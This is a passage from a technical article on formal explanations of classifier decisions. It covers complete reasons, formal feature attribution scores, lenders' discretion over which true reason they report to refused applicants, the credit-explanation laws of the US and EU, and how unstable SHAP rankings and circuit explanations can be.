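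Such a proof shows that the lender followed the procedure, but LIME's output, unlike an abductive explanation, does not guarantee the decision. A customer could receive a correctly computed explanation that misrepresents the model.

The same cryptography could support a direct test for bias. Yadav and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement in NP, that is, every statement with a short proof. "This decision would be the same if the applicant's sex were different" has one, because running the committed model twice proves it. "Income alone guarantees this approval" generally doesn't, because it covers every combination of the other features. If the model is a decision tree, though, a program can check that statement in polynomial time, so the lender could prove it too.

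A lender could also make a claim about its applicants as a whole, for example that changing an applicant's sex would alter at most 1% of decisions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how an auditor can check a model owner's claimed statistics with few evaluations of the model. To catch an error of size g, the auditor needs a sample of about 1/g² records but only has to evaluate the model on about 1/g of them. For an error of one percentage point, the auditor needs roughly 10,000 records and 100 evaluations, ignoring constants. The parties can also agree on one public sample, which the owner evaluates once and later auditors reuse. This check can miss bias that affects a smaller share of applicants than g, even though a single affected pair would prove the classifier is biased.

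## One summary in place of many explanations

A lender whose decision has a million explanations can report only a few of them, and someone has to choose which. A summary of all of them would avoid that choice. Researchers have proposed two kinds of summary. One is a logical formula equivalent to the full list of explanations, and the other is a score for each feature that reflects how often it occurs in the list.

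### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its abductive explanations, joined by "or". For the first couple's loan, it is

(salary 1 and age 1) or (salary 1 and age 2) or (salary 2 and age 1) or (salary 2 and age 2),

where "salary 1" means that the first salary keeps its present value. This simplifies to

(salary 1 or salary 2) and (age 1 or age 2).

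The short form has one clause for each contrastive explanation. For the bank with 20 either-or pairs, 20 clauses with two features each replace 1,048,576 explanations with 20 features each.

The formula contains the same information as the list. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of conditions that make the formula true. One can also use the formula to check whether a set of features is sufficient, by marking the conditions on those features as true and all others as false. The formula is then true exactly when the set contains an abductive explanation, that is, when the set is sufficient.

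The complete reason can be short even when the abductive and contrastive lists are both long. The unanimous election with 21 votes has 352,716 explanations of each kind, but its complete reason is that at least 11 of the votes stay the same. A circuit that counts the votes one by one can express this. It needs one node for each pair of running totals of unchanged and changed votes. Each total runs from 0 to 10 before the result is certain, so 121 nodes are enough.

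### Which classifiers allow it

For a decision tree that asks about each yes/no feature at most once per path, a program can build the complete reason in one pass from the leaves upwards. A leaf counts as true if it has the instance's class, and as false otherwise. At each question, the program combines the formulas for the two branches into

A and (x or B),

where A is the formula for the branch that the instance takes, B is the formula for the other branch, and x means that the feature in the question keeps its value. If x holds, only A has to guarantee the class. If the feature is free, both branches have to. The full tree with six questions per path has 3,263,442 explanations, but this method gives a formula that mentions each of the tree's 63 features just once.

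Darwiche and Hirth prove that the method takes linear time for all decision-DNNF circuits. Other classifiers must first be converted into a suitable circuit, which can take far longer. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) convert classifiers that compute each class's probability from a network of related variables. Their program works through the features in groups and stops as soon as the values so far determine whether an input belongs to a given class.

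In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) convert random forests into circuits. They write one formula per tree and pass the formulas through a sorting network. Each component of the network takes two inputs and outputs whether at least one is true and whether both are true. With five trees and two classes, the network's third output is true exactly when at least three trees vote for the class. A further conversion produces a decision graph, from which a program can compute the complete reason in linear time. The whole process takes more computation than a SAT-based search for one explanation, but the SAT formulas contain auxiliary variables, so they cannot directly provide a complete reason.

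No such conversion can be fast for every forest unless P = NP, because the complete reason doubles as a sufficiency check.

### What a reader can learn from the formula

Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to define "because" strictly. A classifier made a decision "because" of certain features only if those features form the complete reason, which means the decision has no other explanation. The bank can tell the refused couple that it turned them down because of their ages. It cannot give the approved couple any such reason, but it can say that it would have approved them even if the first partner had earned too little and been too old, because the second partner earns enough and is young enough. A program can check both kinds of statement quickly once it has the complete reason in circuit form.

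Testing a decision for bias is also easy. The test sets the protected features to false and all others to true, and the decision is biased exactly when the formula evaluates to false.

But a protected feature can appear in the formula even if the formula does not depend on it. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits April, who passed the entrance exam, is a first-time applicant, and has good grades and work experience. Each of the two explanations for her admission consists of passing the exam, being a first-time applicant, and having either good grades or work experience. Neither includes her hometown, but the circuit that their method produces does. An auditor who searched the circuit for protected features would raise a false alarm. Deciding whether a formula without negations depends on a given feature is NP-complete in general.

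The complete reason is therefore unique only in its meaning. A lender can write it in different ways, and some may be much easier to read than others. Twenty clauses with two features each are easy to follow, but the median decision of the lending tree in Audemard and colleagues' study would need 157 clauses in the same form.

The formula also covers only the instance's own values. Ji and Darwiche discuss a patient whom a classifier labels as susceptible to a disease. She is 55 or over, is overweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is her age together with either her blood type or her weight. The general reason is a longer formula, but it gives a doctor more information because it also includes other values that would lead to the same decision. For patients of 55 or over, type A or B is enough at any weight, type AB is enough unless the weight is normal, and type O is enough only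 if the patient is overweight.

Every condition in a complete reason must be true of the instance, so a reader can catch some mistakes without software. Zhang and Darwiche give an instance in which feature F is false, but the complete reason they print for it includes the condition that F is true. The formula would be correct if F were true in the instance, and the rest of their example suggests that they meant it to be.

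### Scoring features by how often they occur

A list of scores is easier to read than a formula. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature as

FFA(i) = (number of abductive explanations that contain i) / (number of abductive explanations).

In one example, a model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000. The explanations are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 1 and the other two features score 0.5.

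For the first couple's loan, each feature is in two of the four explanations and scores 0.5. Suppose a second bank approves a couple if both salaries are high enough or both ages are low enough. For the same couple, the explanations are {1,2} and {3,4}, and every feature again scores 0.5. If both salaries fell, the first bank would refuse the loan and the second would still grant it. If one partner's salary fell and that partner were also too old, but the other partner still met both conditions, the first bank would grant the loan and the second would refuse it. The scores do not show how the features combine, so a couple who saw only the scores could not tell which changes would make the bank refuse the loan.

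Only the two extreme scores have a clear logical meaning. A feature scores 1 exactly when it is necessary and 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores can therefore mislead in a bias audit. If sex is the only protected feature and scores 0.99, the decision is not biased, because at least one explanation leaves sex out. Sex scores about one in a million for the man in the previous section, who has over a million explanations, but any score above 0 proves that the classifier is biased.

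### The cost of exact and approximate scores

Computing a score exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether the feature is relevant. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) proves that exact computation is #P-hard even if all the contrastive explanations are already known and each has only two features. The proof shows how to count the explanations from two scores.

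The couple's loan illustrates the method. Its contrastive explanations are {1,2} and {3,4}, and feature 1 scores 0.5. Add a copy of the problem with new features, {5,6} and {7,8}, and pair feature 1 with each new feature: {1,5}, {1,6}, {1,7} and {1,8}. An abductive explanation that contains feature 1 also needs feature 3 or 4, plus one of the copy's four explanations, which makes eight. One without feature 1 must contain 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, plus 3 or 4, which makes two. Feature 1 therefore scores 0.8 in the larger problem. If p and q are the scores in the original and larger problems, the original number of explanations is

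(1/p − 1) / (1/q − 1) = (2 − 1) / (1.25 − 1) = 4.

Computing exact scores is #P-hard for decision trees too, because a small tree can have any given list of contrastive explanations. In practice, the circuits that Audemard and colleagues used to count a tree's explanations could also be used to compute the scores, by repeating the count with one feature left out.

For larger models, both papers estimate the scores from a partial list of abductive explanations. They use the SAT-based method from the section on monotonic classifiers, but set it to look for contrastive explanations. The method also finds varied abductive explanations along the way, and one can stop the search at any time and compute the scores from those found so far.

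Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey tested this on boosted trees that classify images shrunk to 100 pixels, for which they could also compute exact scores. The table shows the average total difference from the exact scores across all 100 pixels.

| Images | LIME | SHAP | FFA, 10 seconds | FFA, 2 minutes | FFA, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 4.62 | 2.67 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
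| Chest X-rays | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 3.39 | 1.64 |

LIME and SHAP take less than a second per image, and neither tries to estimate FFA, so the first two columns show disagreement with FFA rather than error. After ten seconds, the estimated pixel ranking for the digits was only slightly closer to the exact ranking than SHAP's. Computing exact scores for full-size images with 784 pixels was infeasible, so the researchers compared their estimates with a two-hour run of the same method. That comparison shows how much the scores were still changing, but not how far they were from the exact scores.

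A random sample of 1,000 explanations would usually give each score to within about 0.03, but the search does not pick explanations at random, so this accuracy is not guaranteed. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general.

Yu, Farr and colleagues also timed the computation of exact scores for 75 decisions by boosted trees on small images and short texts. The search described above gave good early estimates but took 5.4 hours on average to finish. A search directly for abductive explanations took 54 minutes, but its early estimates were worse. Starting with the first search and switching to the second gave good early estimates and took 58 minutes on average. The slowest decision still took more than eight hours.

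### Axioms for combining explanations

Counting is only one way to turn explanations into scores. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, start from conditions that a good score should meet:

- A feature that is in no explanation scores 0.
- Renumbering the features does not change their scores.
- A feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, and additional ones never lower it.
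- The scores add up to a specified total.

If the total is the combined size of all the explanations, only the Holler-Packel index meets these conditions. It counts the explanations that contain the feature. If the total is the number of explanations, only the Deegan-Packel index meets them. It gives a feature 1/2 for each two-feature explanation that contains it, 1/3 for each three-feature explanation, and so on. A third method, the Responsibility index, follows from a different set of conditions. Its score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

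In one of their examples, the decision on an applicant has three explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. The Holler-Packel index gives all four features 1. The other two indices give credit score and bank balance 1 each, but age and purpose only 0.5 each, because neither is enough alone.

Biradar and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four conditions if the total must always be 1. A small example shows why. If {1} is the only explanation, feature 1 must score 1. Adding {2} as a second explanation doesn't change which explanations contain feature 1, so feature 1 must still score 1. By the same reasoning, feature 2 must also score 1, which makes the total 2.

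They describe FFA as identical to the Holler-Packel index, but FFA divides the count by the number of explanations. In the small example, feature 1's FFA drops from 1 to 0.5, which violates the third condition. The two methods always rank the features of a single decision in the same order, but the uniqueness theorem applies only to the undivided count.

Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices on classifiers built to hide bias. These classifiers used race to classify realistic inputs and harmless features to classify unrealistic ones, which misleads tools that sample artificial inputs. On data about criminal defendants, all three indices ranked race first for at least 84% of people. LIME never ranked race first on the classifier designed to fool it, and SHAP did so for 42% of people on the one designed to fool SHAP. The Responsibility index also ranked each of two harmless features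 first or joint first for about 60% of people, so it was less informative than its result for race suggests. All three indices required a full list of explanations for each person.

### Shapley values without a list

Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP measures the wrong thing. They keep the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among players, but base the credit on sufficiency instead of the classifier's average output. Suppose someone fixes the features one at a time in a random order. The feature that makes the fixed set sufficient for the decision gets the credit. A feature's corrected score is the share of all orders in which it gets the credit.

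Each feature in the couple's loan scores 0.25. For the tree in the first section whose only explanation is {1}, feature 1 now scores 1 and the others score 0. With SHAP's own measure, feature 1 scored 0. In general, a corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, and the classes don't have to be numbers.

This method doesn't need a list of explanations. Because fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, a program can find the deciding feature in an ordering of 30 features with about five sufficiency checks. Sampling 10,000 random orderings takes about 50,000 checks, or about 42 minutes at 0.05 seconds per check, and usually estimates each score to within 0.01. Computing exact scores is much harder. For a linear classifier, they are the Shapley values of a weighted voting game, which are #P-complete to compute.

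When the sufficiency check is too hard, Létoffé and colleagues' program nuSHAP tests sets of features only against a sample of inputs, so the scores no longer reflect proven guarantees.

The four kinds of score can give conflicting results for the same list of explanations. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income, or who have a guarantor and at least one of ten documents. An applicant with all of these has 11 explanations: {income}, and the guarantor paired with each of the ten documents. In the table, weighted FFA is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the number of explanations.

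| Feature | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility | Corrected Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Guarantor | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Each document | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Income alone guarantees the loan, but FFA gives it the same score as a single document because the guarantor can be combined with ten different documents. If the lender accepted only one kind of document, income and the guarantor would both have an FFA of 0.5. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) calls FFA an unbiased measure of each feature's influence. FFA avoids favouring any explanation by weighting them all equally, but that weighting is itself a choice, and here it determines which feature ranks first. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) derives more scores from other voting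 indices, so a lender that reports scores instead of choosing an explanation still has to choose an index.

### Checking a reported summary

If the bank reports {1,3} to the couple, an auditor can verify it with three sufficiency checks. Verifying a complete reason is harder, because the auditor must also show that no explanation is missing. For monotonic classifiers, this can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment.

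A score gives the auditor no set of features to check. A single explanation without the first salary would refute a reported score of 1, and a single explanation with it would refute a score of 0. But if the bank reported an FFA of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the auditor would generally have to count the explanations to prove the score wrong.

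## A lender that chooses which reason to report

A lender usually gives refused applicants a few reasons of its choosing rather than a formula or a table of scores. When several explanations of a refusal are true, the lender can report whichever suits it best. Formal proofs rule out false explanations, but they don't determine which true one the lender reports.

### One refusal, two true explanations

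Suppose a lender has two requirements. Applicants must have an income of at least $30,000 or savings of at least $10,000. They must also owe at most $5,000 or have spent at least 24 months in their current job. Dana earns $26,000, has saved $4,000, owes $8,000 and started her job 18 months ago. She meets neither requirement, so the lender refuses her application.

The refusal has two abductive explanations, {income, savings} and {debts, job}. Each covers both ways of meeting one requirement, so it guarantees a refusal whatever values the other two features take. The two explanations share no features, so no feature is necessary.

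To get the loan, Dana has to change at least one feature from each explanation. She has four ways of doing so.

| Features to change | What Dana would have to do |
|---|---|
| Income and debts | Earn $4,000 more and repay $3,000 |
| Income and job | Earn $4,000 more and stay six more months |
| Savings and debts | Save $6,000 more and repay $3,000 |
| Savings and job | Save $6,000 more and stay six more months |

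Either reason would be true, but Dana could act on it and still be refused. If the lender reports only {income, savings}, she may look for a better-paid job. A new one at $31,000 would meet the first requirement but reset her time in the job to zero. The lender would refuse her again, and unless she repaid $3,000, she would have to wait two years instead of six months. If the lender reports only {debts, job}, she may spend $3,000 of her savings on her debts. That would meet the second requirement, but her income and her remaining $1,000 of savings would still guarantee a refusal.

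A second lender gives one point per $1,000 of income and ten per year in the job, subtracts one per $1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 38. Dana has 26 + 15 − 8 = 33. She could gain the other five points by earning $5,000 more, staying in her job six more months or repaying $5,000. Any one of these changes would get her approved, so the only abductive explanation for her rejection is {income, job, debts}. This lender can't choose between abductive explanations, but it can still choose which of the three remedies to mention.

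### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a creditor to disclose all the principal reasons. They must accurately describe factors that the creditor considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

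The interpretation does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons either. It describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who barely passed, and the other the average for all applicants. Suppose the second lender's averages are as follows.

| Factor | Dana's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
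|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Time in job | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Debts | −8 | −12 | −9 |

The first method ranks time in the job first, since Dana is five points below average there and four below on income. The second ranks income first, since she is nine points below average there and two below on time in the job. Neither would select her debts, because she owes less than the average applicant in either group, even though repaying $5,000 would have got her the loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither method compares an applicant with the boundary between approval and refusal. A principal reason in this sense is therefore different from a necessary feature, and a lender can follow the official method and still omit a necessary feature.

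The first lender would probably break the rule if it gave Dana only one of the two explanations, since she failed two requirements and each was enough for a refusal. The lender would be safer listing all four factors in the notice. But because the lender wouldn't have to say how the factors combine, Dana might think she had to fix all four.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on this duty on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In one, from 2023, the CFPB told creditors that use AI not to rely on the checklist in the official sample forms if it did not contain the specific and accurate reasons. The other was an earlier circular about complex algorithms. The official interpretation still requires creditors to give the actual reasons. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, and removed the test under which a neutral rule could count as discriminatory because of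 its effects. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and none of them concerns the notice of reasons.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their data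 it used. If it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

An abductive explanation alone would probably not satisfy the Court. {income, savings} guarantees Dana's refusal, but it omits her debts and her time in the job, which the lender also used.

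The EU's AI Act adds a second right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

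Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but did not change Article 86 or the Act's general starting date. Article 86's practical force before December 2027 is less certain, for two reasons. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. And if a system is already in use when those sections start to apply, the Act will cover its private operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with an existing scoring system may therefore have no duty to explain its decisions under Article 86 until it redesigns that system, although its duties under the GDPR remain.

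None of these laws requires an explanation to be unique or a lender to list every combination of facts that would have guaranteed the refusal. Regulation B comes closest to requiring completeness, but it lets the creditor choose the method for deciding which reasons are principal.

### The case against the lender's discretion

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish settings where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, as when an engineer is debugging a model, from settings where their interests conflict, as when a bank refuses an applicant who may contest the decision. The bank knows that the applicant could use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to challenge.

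Such an incentive matters more if an examiner has no single true reason to compare with the bank's report. Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by complicated models have no such reason, even for an expert who can inspect everything. They argue that there are only different ways of summarising the model, each of which depends on choices. They used four popular methods to explain one prediction by a model that predicted people's incomes from 12 features. SHAP attributed a lot to the first feature, while DiCE, a tool that looks for changes that would alter the decision, attributed the most to the ninth. A bank can affect the result through its choice of method, settings, comparison data and model.

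They also doubt that explanations create trust in this setting. We trust an expert's explanations when we can test them and when the expert would lose something by misleading us. Both usually require a long relationship, but someone who is refused a loan may deal with the lender only once.

Barocas and colleagues similarly conclude that a lender gains a new power over applicants when it decides which of a model's features to leave out of an explanation. Principal reasons mention only some features, and so do counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. The lender has to omit some features, because a full list would overwhelm people and could reveal the model, but it can choose which to omit in the applicant's interest or in its own.

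One of their examples concerns an applicant who could get credit with $5,000 more income or six more months in the job, as Dana could with the second lender. To report the smallest change, a program needs a figure for how many dollars of income count the same as a year in the job. If the figure is $5,000, six months is the smaller change. At $10,000 the two changes are equal, and at any higher figure the program reports income. Lenders usually derive the figure from their own data, which don't measure what is easier for Dana. In another example, a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to assume an interest rate, and it could pick the most profitable one without telling the applicant that a cheaper loan was possible.

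*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies several types of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly all existing tools generate the same one. The tool's designers have therefore usually chosen the type before the lender chooses which reason to report, whether or not another type would be more useful.

### What a proof takes out of the lender's hands

Bordt and colleagues aim their argument at heuristic tools, and part of it does not apply to formal explanations. SHAP and DiCE disagree because they measure different things. Two correct programs for abductive explanations may also return different results, but both come from the same fixed list, and anyone with access to the model can check them. The lender cannot add to that list by changing the settings or the comparison data, though it still designs the model and may influence which inputs count as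 possible in the check.

Two abductive explanations also never contradict each other, because every possible applicant who matches one gets the decision it guarantees. A lender that checks only past records loses this protection. According to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, explanations computed from a sample can be incoherent as a set.

Dana failed both of the first lender's requirements, so the lack of a single true reason is not a defect of the method. A tool that always returned one "true reason" would misdescribe her refusal. A simpler model would not remove the lender's choice of which reason to report, although Bordt and colleagues recommend interpretable models to anyone unwilling to give companies discretion. The first lender's rule fits in two sentences and still gives two explanations. Its simplicity would help Dana only if the lender published the rule.

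The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations puts an exact limit on the lender's freedom. A lender can leave a group of features out of the explanation only if changing those features alone could not have changed the decision. The first lender can leave out debts and job, because improving both would not have been enough. It cannot leave out both income and debts, because Dana would have got the loan by improving those two.

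This limit matters most for discrimination. If a different sex alone would have changed a decision, every abductive explanation of it includes sex, so a lender that gives one has to mention sex. A lender that reports remedies could leave it out. In the guarantor example from the bias audit, it could truthfully tell the refused woman with a guarantor that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a man. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations might conceal a decision's dependence on characteristics such as race. For this purpose, requiring an abductive explanation is better than letting the lender pick a counterfactual.

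The formal reply is much weaker when the applicant wants to know what to do next. The explanation {income, savings} is true, sufficient and free of superfluous features, yet Dana could act on it and be worse off. The proof covers only her application as it stood, so it guarantees nothing about one with a higher salary and a new job. Barocas and colleagues describe the same danger for counterfactual explanations, where an applicant who isn't told that length of employment counts may change jobs to raise her income and be rejected again.

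Bordt and colleagues would rather have examiners test decisions directly than test explanations. This is often the right way to check for bias, since an examiner can rerun the classifier with the applicant's sex changed and see whether the decision changes, without needing an explanation. Direct testing doesn't help Dana, who can't run the lender's model and needs the lender to tell her something useful.

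### Remedies and their costs

Several disclosures would reduce the lender's discretion without requiring it to list every explanation. In the table, n is the number of features in the model, and k is the number in an abductive explanation the lender has already found. The last column is for Dana's application to the first lender, after that lender has reported {income, savings}.

| Remedy | Extra sufficiency checks, at most | What Dana would learn |
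|---|---|---|
| Say whether the explanation is the only one | k | It is not |
| Name the necessary features | None beyond those k | There are none |
| Give a second explanation | A further n − 1 | {debts, job} |
| Give a complete set of changes | n | For example, save $6,000 more and repay $3,000 |
| Fix the search order in advance | None | Nothing more |

With 30 features, an explanation that uses eight of them, and 0.05 seconds per check, as with the boosted trees in the section on ensembles, all five together take less than four seconds. For large neural networks, even the first explanation may be too hard to compute, in which case the lender can't promise any of this.

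Saying whether the explanation is unique takes little effort and reveals little about the model. If the lender told Dana, "Your income and savings were enough for a refusal, but they were not the only sufficient reason," she would know not to change jobs based on that explanation. If the second lender told her that its explanation was unique, that would be more useful, because she would learn that a large enough change to any one of the three features could have reversed the decision.

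The same checks also identify the necessary features. The lender has no choice about these because they are in every explanation, and changing any one of them alone could reverse the decision. But the list of necessary features is empty for Dana and the first lender, and an applicant could easily misread that as meaning that nothing she changed would matter. The lender should therefore provide the list along with an explanation rather than in place of one.

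Dana's refusal has only two explanations, so a second one tells her everything. When a refusal has thousands, the lender also chooses the second, and it may pick one that differs from the first in a single feature. Requiring the two to differ in many features can make finding the second NP-hard. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) similarly suggests that a diverse set of counterfactual explanations will often be more informative than the single closest one, and applicants can then choose the one that suits their circumstances. Barocas and colleagues argue that every additional explanation reveals more of the model, so companies that want to keep it secret are unlikely to cooperate.

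For someone like Dana, a complete set of changes is probably more useful than a second reason. A contrastive explanation includes at least one feature from every abductive explanation, even those the lender never mentions. If the lender also says how much each feature would have had to change, Dana knows a change that would have got her the loan, however many other reasons there were for refusing it.

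Dana also needs to know what must stay the same. To find out, the lender can treat the improved application as a new instance and compute an abductive explanation of its approval. If she plans to earn $30,000 and reach 24 months in her job, that explanation is {income, job}, so she must not change employers. If she plans to save $10,000 and cut her debts to $5,000, it is {savings, debts}, and she can change jobs freely. This takes one more search of at most n checks. The lender still chooses which plan to report, and it doesn't know which is easier for her, so it would do better to offer two plans or ask her first.

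A lender could also choose a convenient explanation for each applicant separately. Requiring it to try dropping features in an order published in advance prevents this, because the order determines the result and an auditor with access to the model can repeat the search. But if the lender chooses the order, it could pick one that tends to keep awkward features out of its reports. A regulator could set the order instead, or the lender and the applicant could each contribute a random number, as in ExpProof.

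None of these disclosures helps if the lender retrains its model before Dana applies again. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues for the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. An applicant who made the stated changes would then get the loan even if the model had changed. The rule would require no extra computation, but the lender might have to make loans that its new model classifies as too risky.

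## Repeated SHAP runs and circuit evidence: multiplicity without proofs

Dana's refusal had two provably correct explanations, which gave the lender a choice. Methods that prove nothing can also produce several explanations for one decision, so multiplicity is not peculiar to formal explanations. It has three sources:

- A question can have several correct answers, as it did for Dana.
- A question can have one correct answer that a method only estimates, so the result varies with chance or with the analyst's settings.
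- Equally accurate models can make the same decision for different reasons, so the explanation depends on which model the lender happens to use.

A proof removes errors of estimation but leaves the other two sources in place.

### Running SHAP more than once

SHAP scores each feature by how much it shifts the model's output. To score feature i, one picks a set S of other features, keeps them at the instance's values and fills in the rest from a background dataset of other people. Call the model's average output f(S). Keeping feature i as well changes the average to f(S ∪ {i}). The score is a weighted average of this change over every set S that leaves i out:

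φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)).

For a given model, instance and background dataset, this formula gives one exact score per feature. But with 30 features there are about 537 million sets to try for each feature, so general-purpose versions of SHAP sample both the sets and the background data.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the results depend on this sampling. They used two datasets about loans, one about diabetes and one about incomes, and five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every decision five times, usually with a new background sample of 100 records. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, and the researchers compared them in three ways:

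- the distance between the two lists of scores;
- the overlap between the two sets of top three features;
- the similarity of the two full rankings, with more weight on the top.

To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with differences between simulated pairs. For the scores, they drew pairs of lists independently from a distribution that resembles real SHAP scores. For the rankings, they shuffled one ranking twice, with small changes more likely than large ones. A real pair counted as unstable if it differed more than the simulated pairs did on average.

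The share of unstable pairs rounded to 0% for every dataset and model when stability was measured by the distance between scores. The top three features were much less stable. The table shows results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Decisions | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | Decisions with more than one leading feature in five runs |
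|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the income data, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. A lender that ran SHAP five times on the Give Me Some Credit model could choose between at least two leading features for about two-thirds of applicants.

The simulated baselines add little to these figures. Two runs on the same applicant exceed the baseline for scores only if they differ more than two independent random lists would, which is a lenient test. Replacing one feature in the top three is enough to exceed the baseline there, so those percentages are the share of pairs whose top threes differ.

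SHAP rankings can be unstable even for confident predictions. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was in this applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. This is an extreme case. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. Rankings were generally less stable for predictions with a probability between 40% and 60% than for those above 90% or below 10%. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the rankings for confident predictions were sometimes the less stable ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the SHAP scores for confident predictions can be small and close together, so a slight error changes their order.

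More computation reduces the problem. With 1,600 background records instead of 100, the share of Give Me Some Credit pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. For the diabetes data, the share rounded to zero when the background included all 313 training records. That dataset has eight features, so the program could try all 256 possible feature sets. German Credit has too many features to try every set, and about 9% to 13% of its pairs still differed with the full background for most sampling methods and both types of neural network.

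Agreement between runs doesn't prove them right, though. One method replaces the background sample with a compressed summary, which makes repeated runs agree closely. But for decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, its top three features differed from those from a run with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

### How many circuits explain one behaviour

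Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often explain a behaviour with a circuit: some of the network's components, and the connections between them, that together reproduce the behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network, or replace its activity with neutral values, and check whether the behaviour remains. This resembles a sufficiency check, with parts of the network in place of features.

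Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed it perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a larger experiment, no network had exactly one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for those with five.

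Sampling error can't explain the 85 circuits, because the researchers tried every candidate. But the count includes circuits with superfluous parts, so it isn't comparable with a count of abductive explanations, which have none. If superfluous parts were allowed, the first couple's loan would have nine explanations instead of four.

Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Each can be combined with all of the earlier layers to form a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. They point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behavior, though it is more of a problem for someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism.

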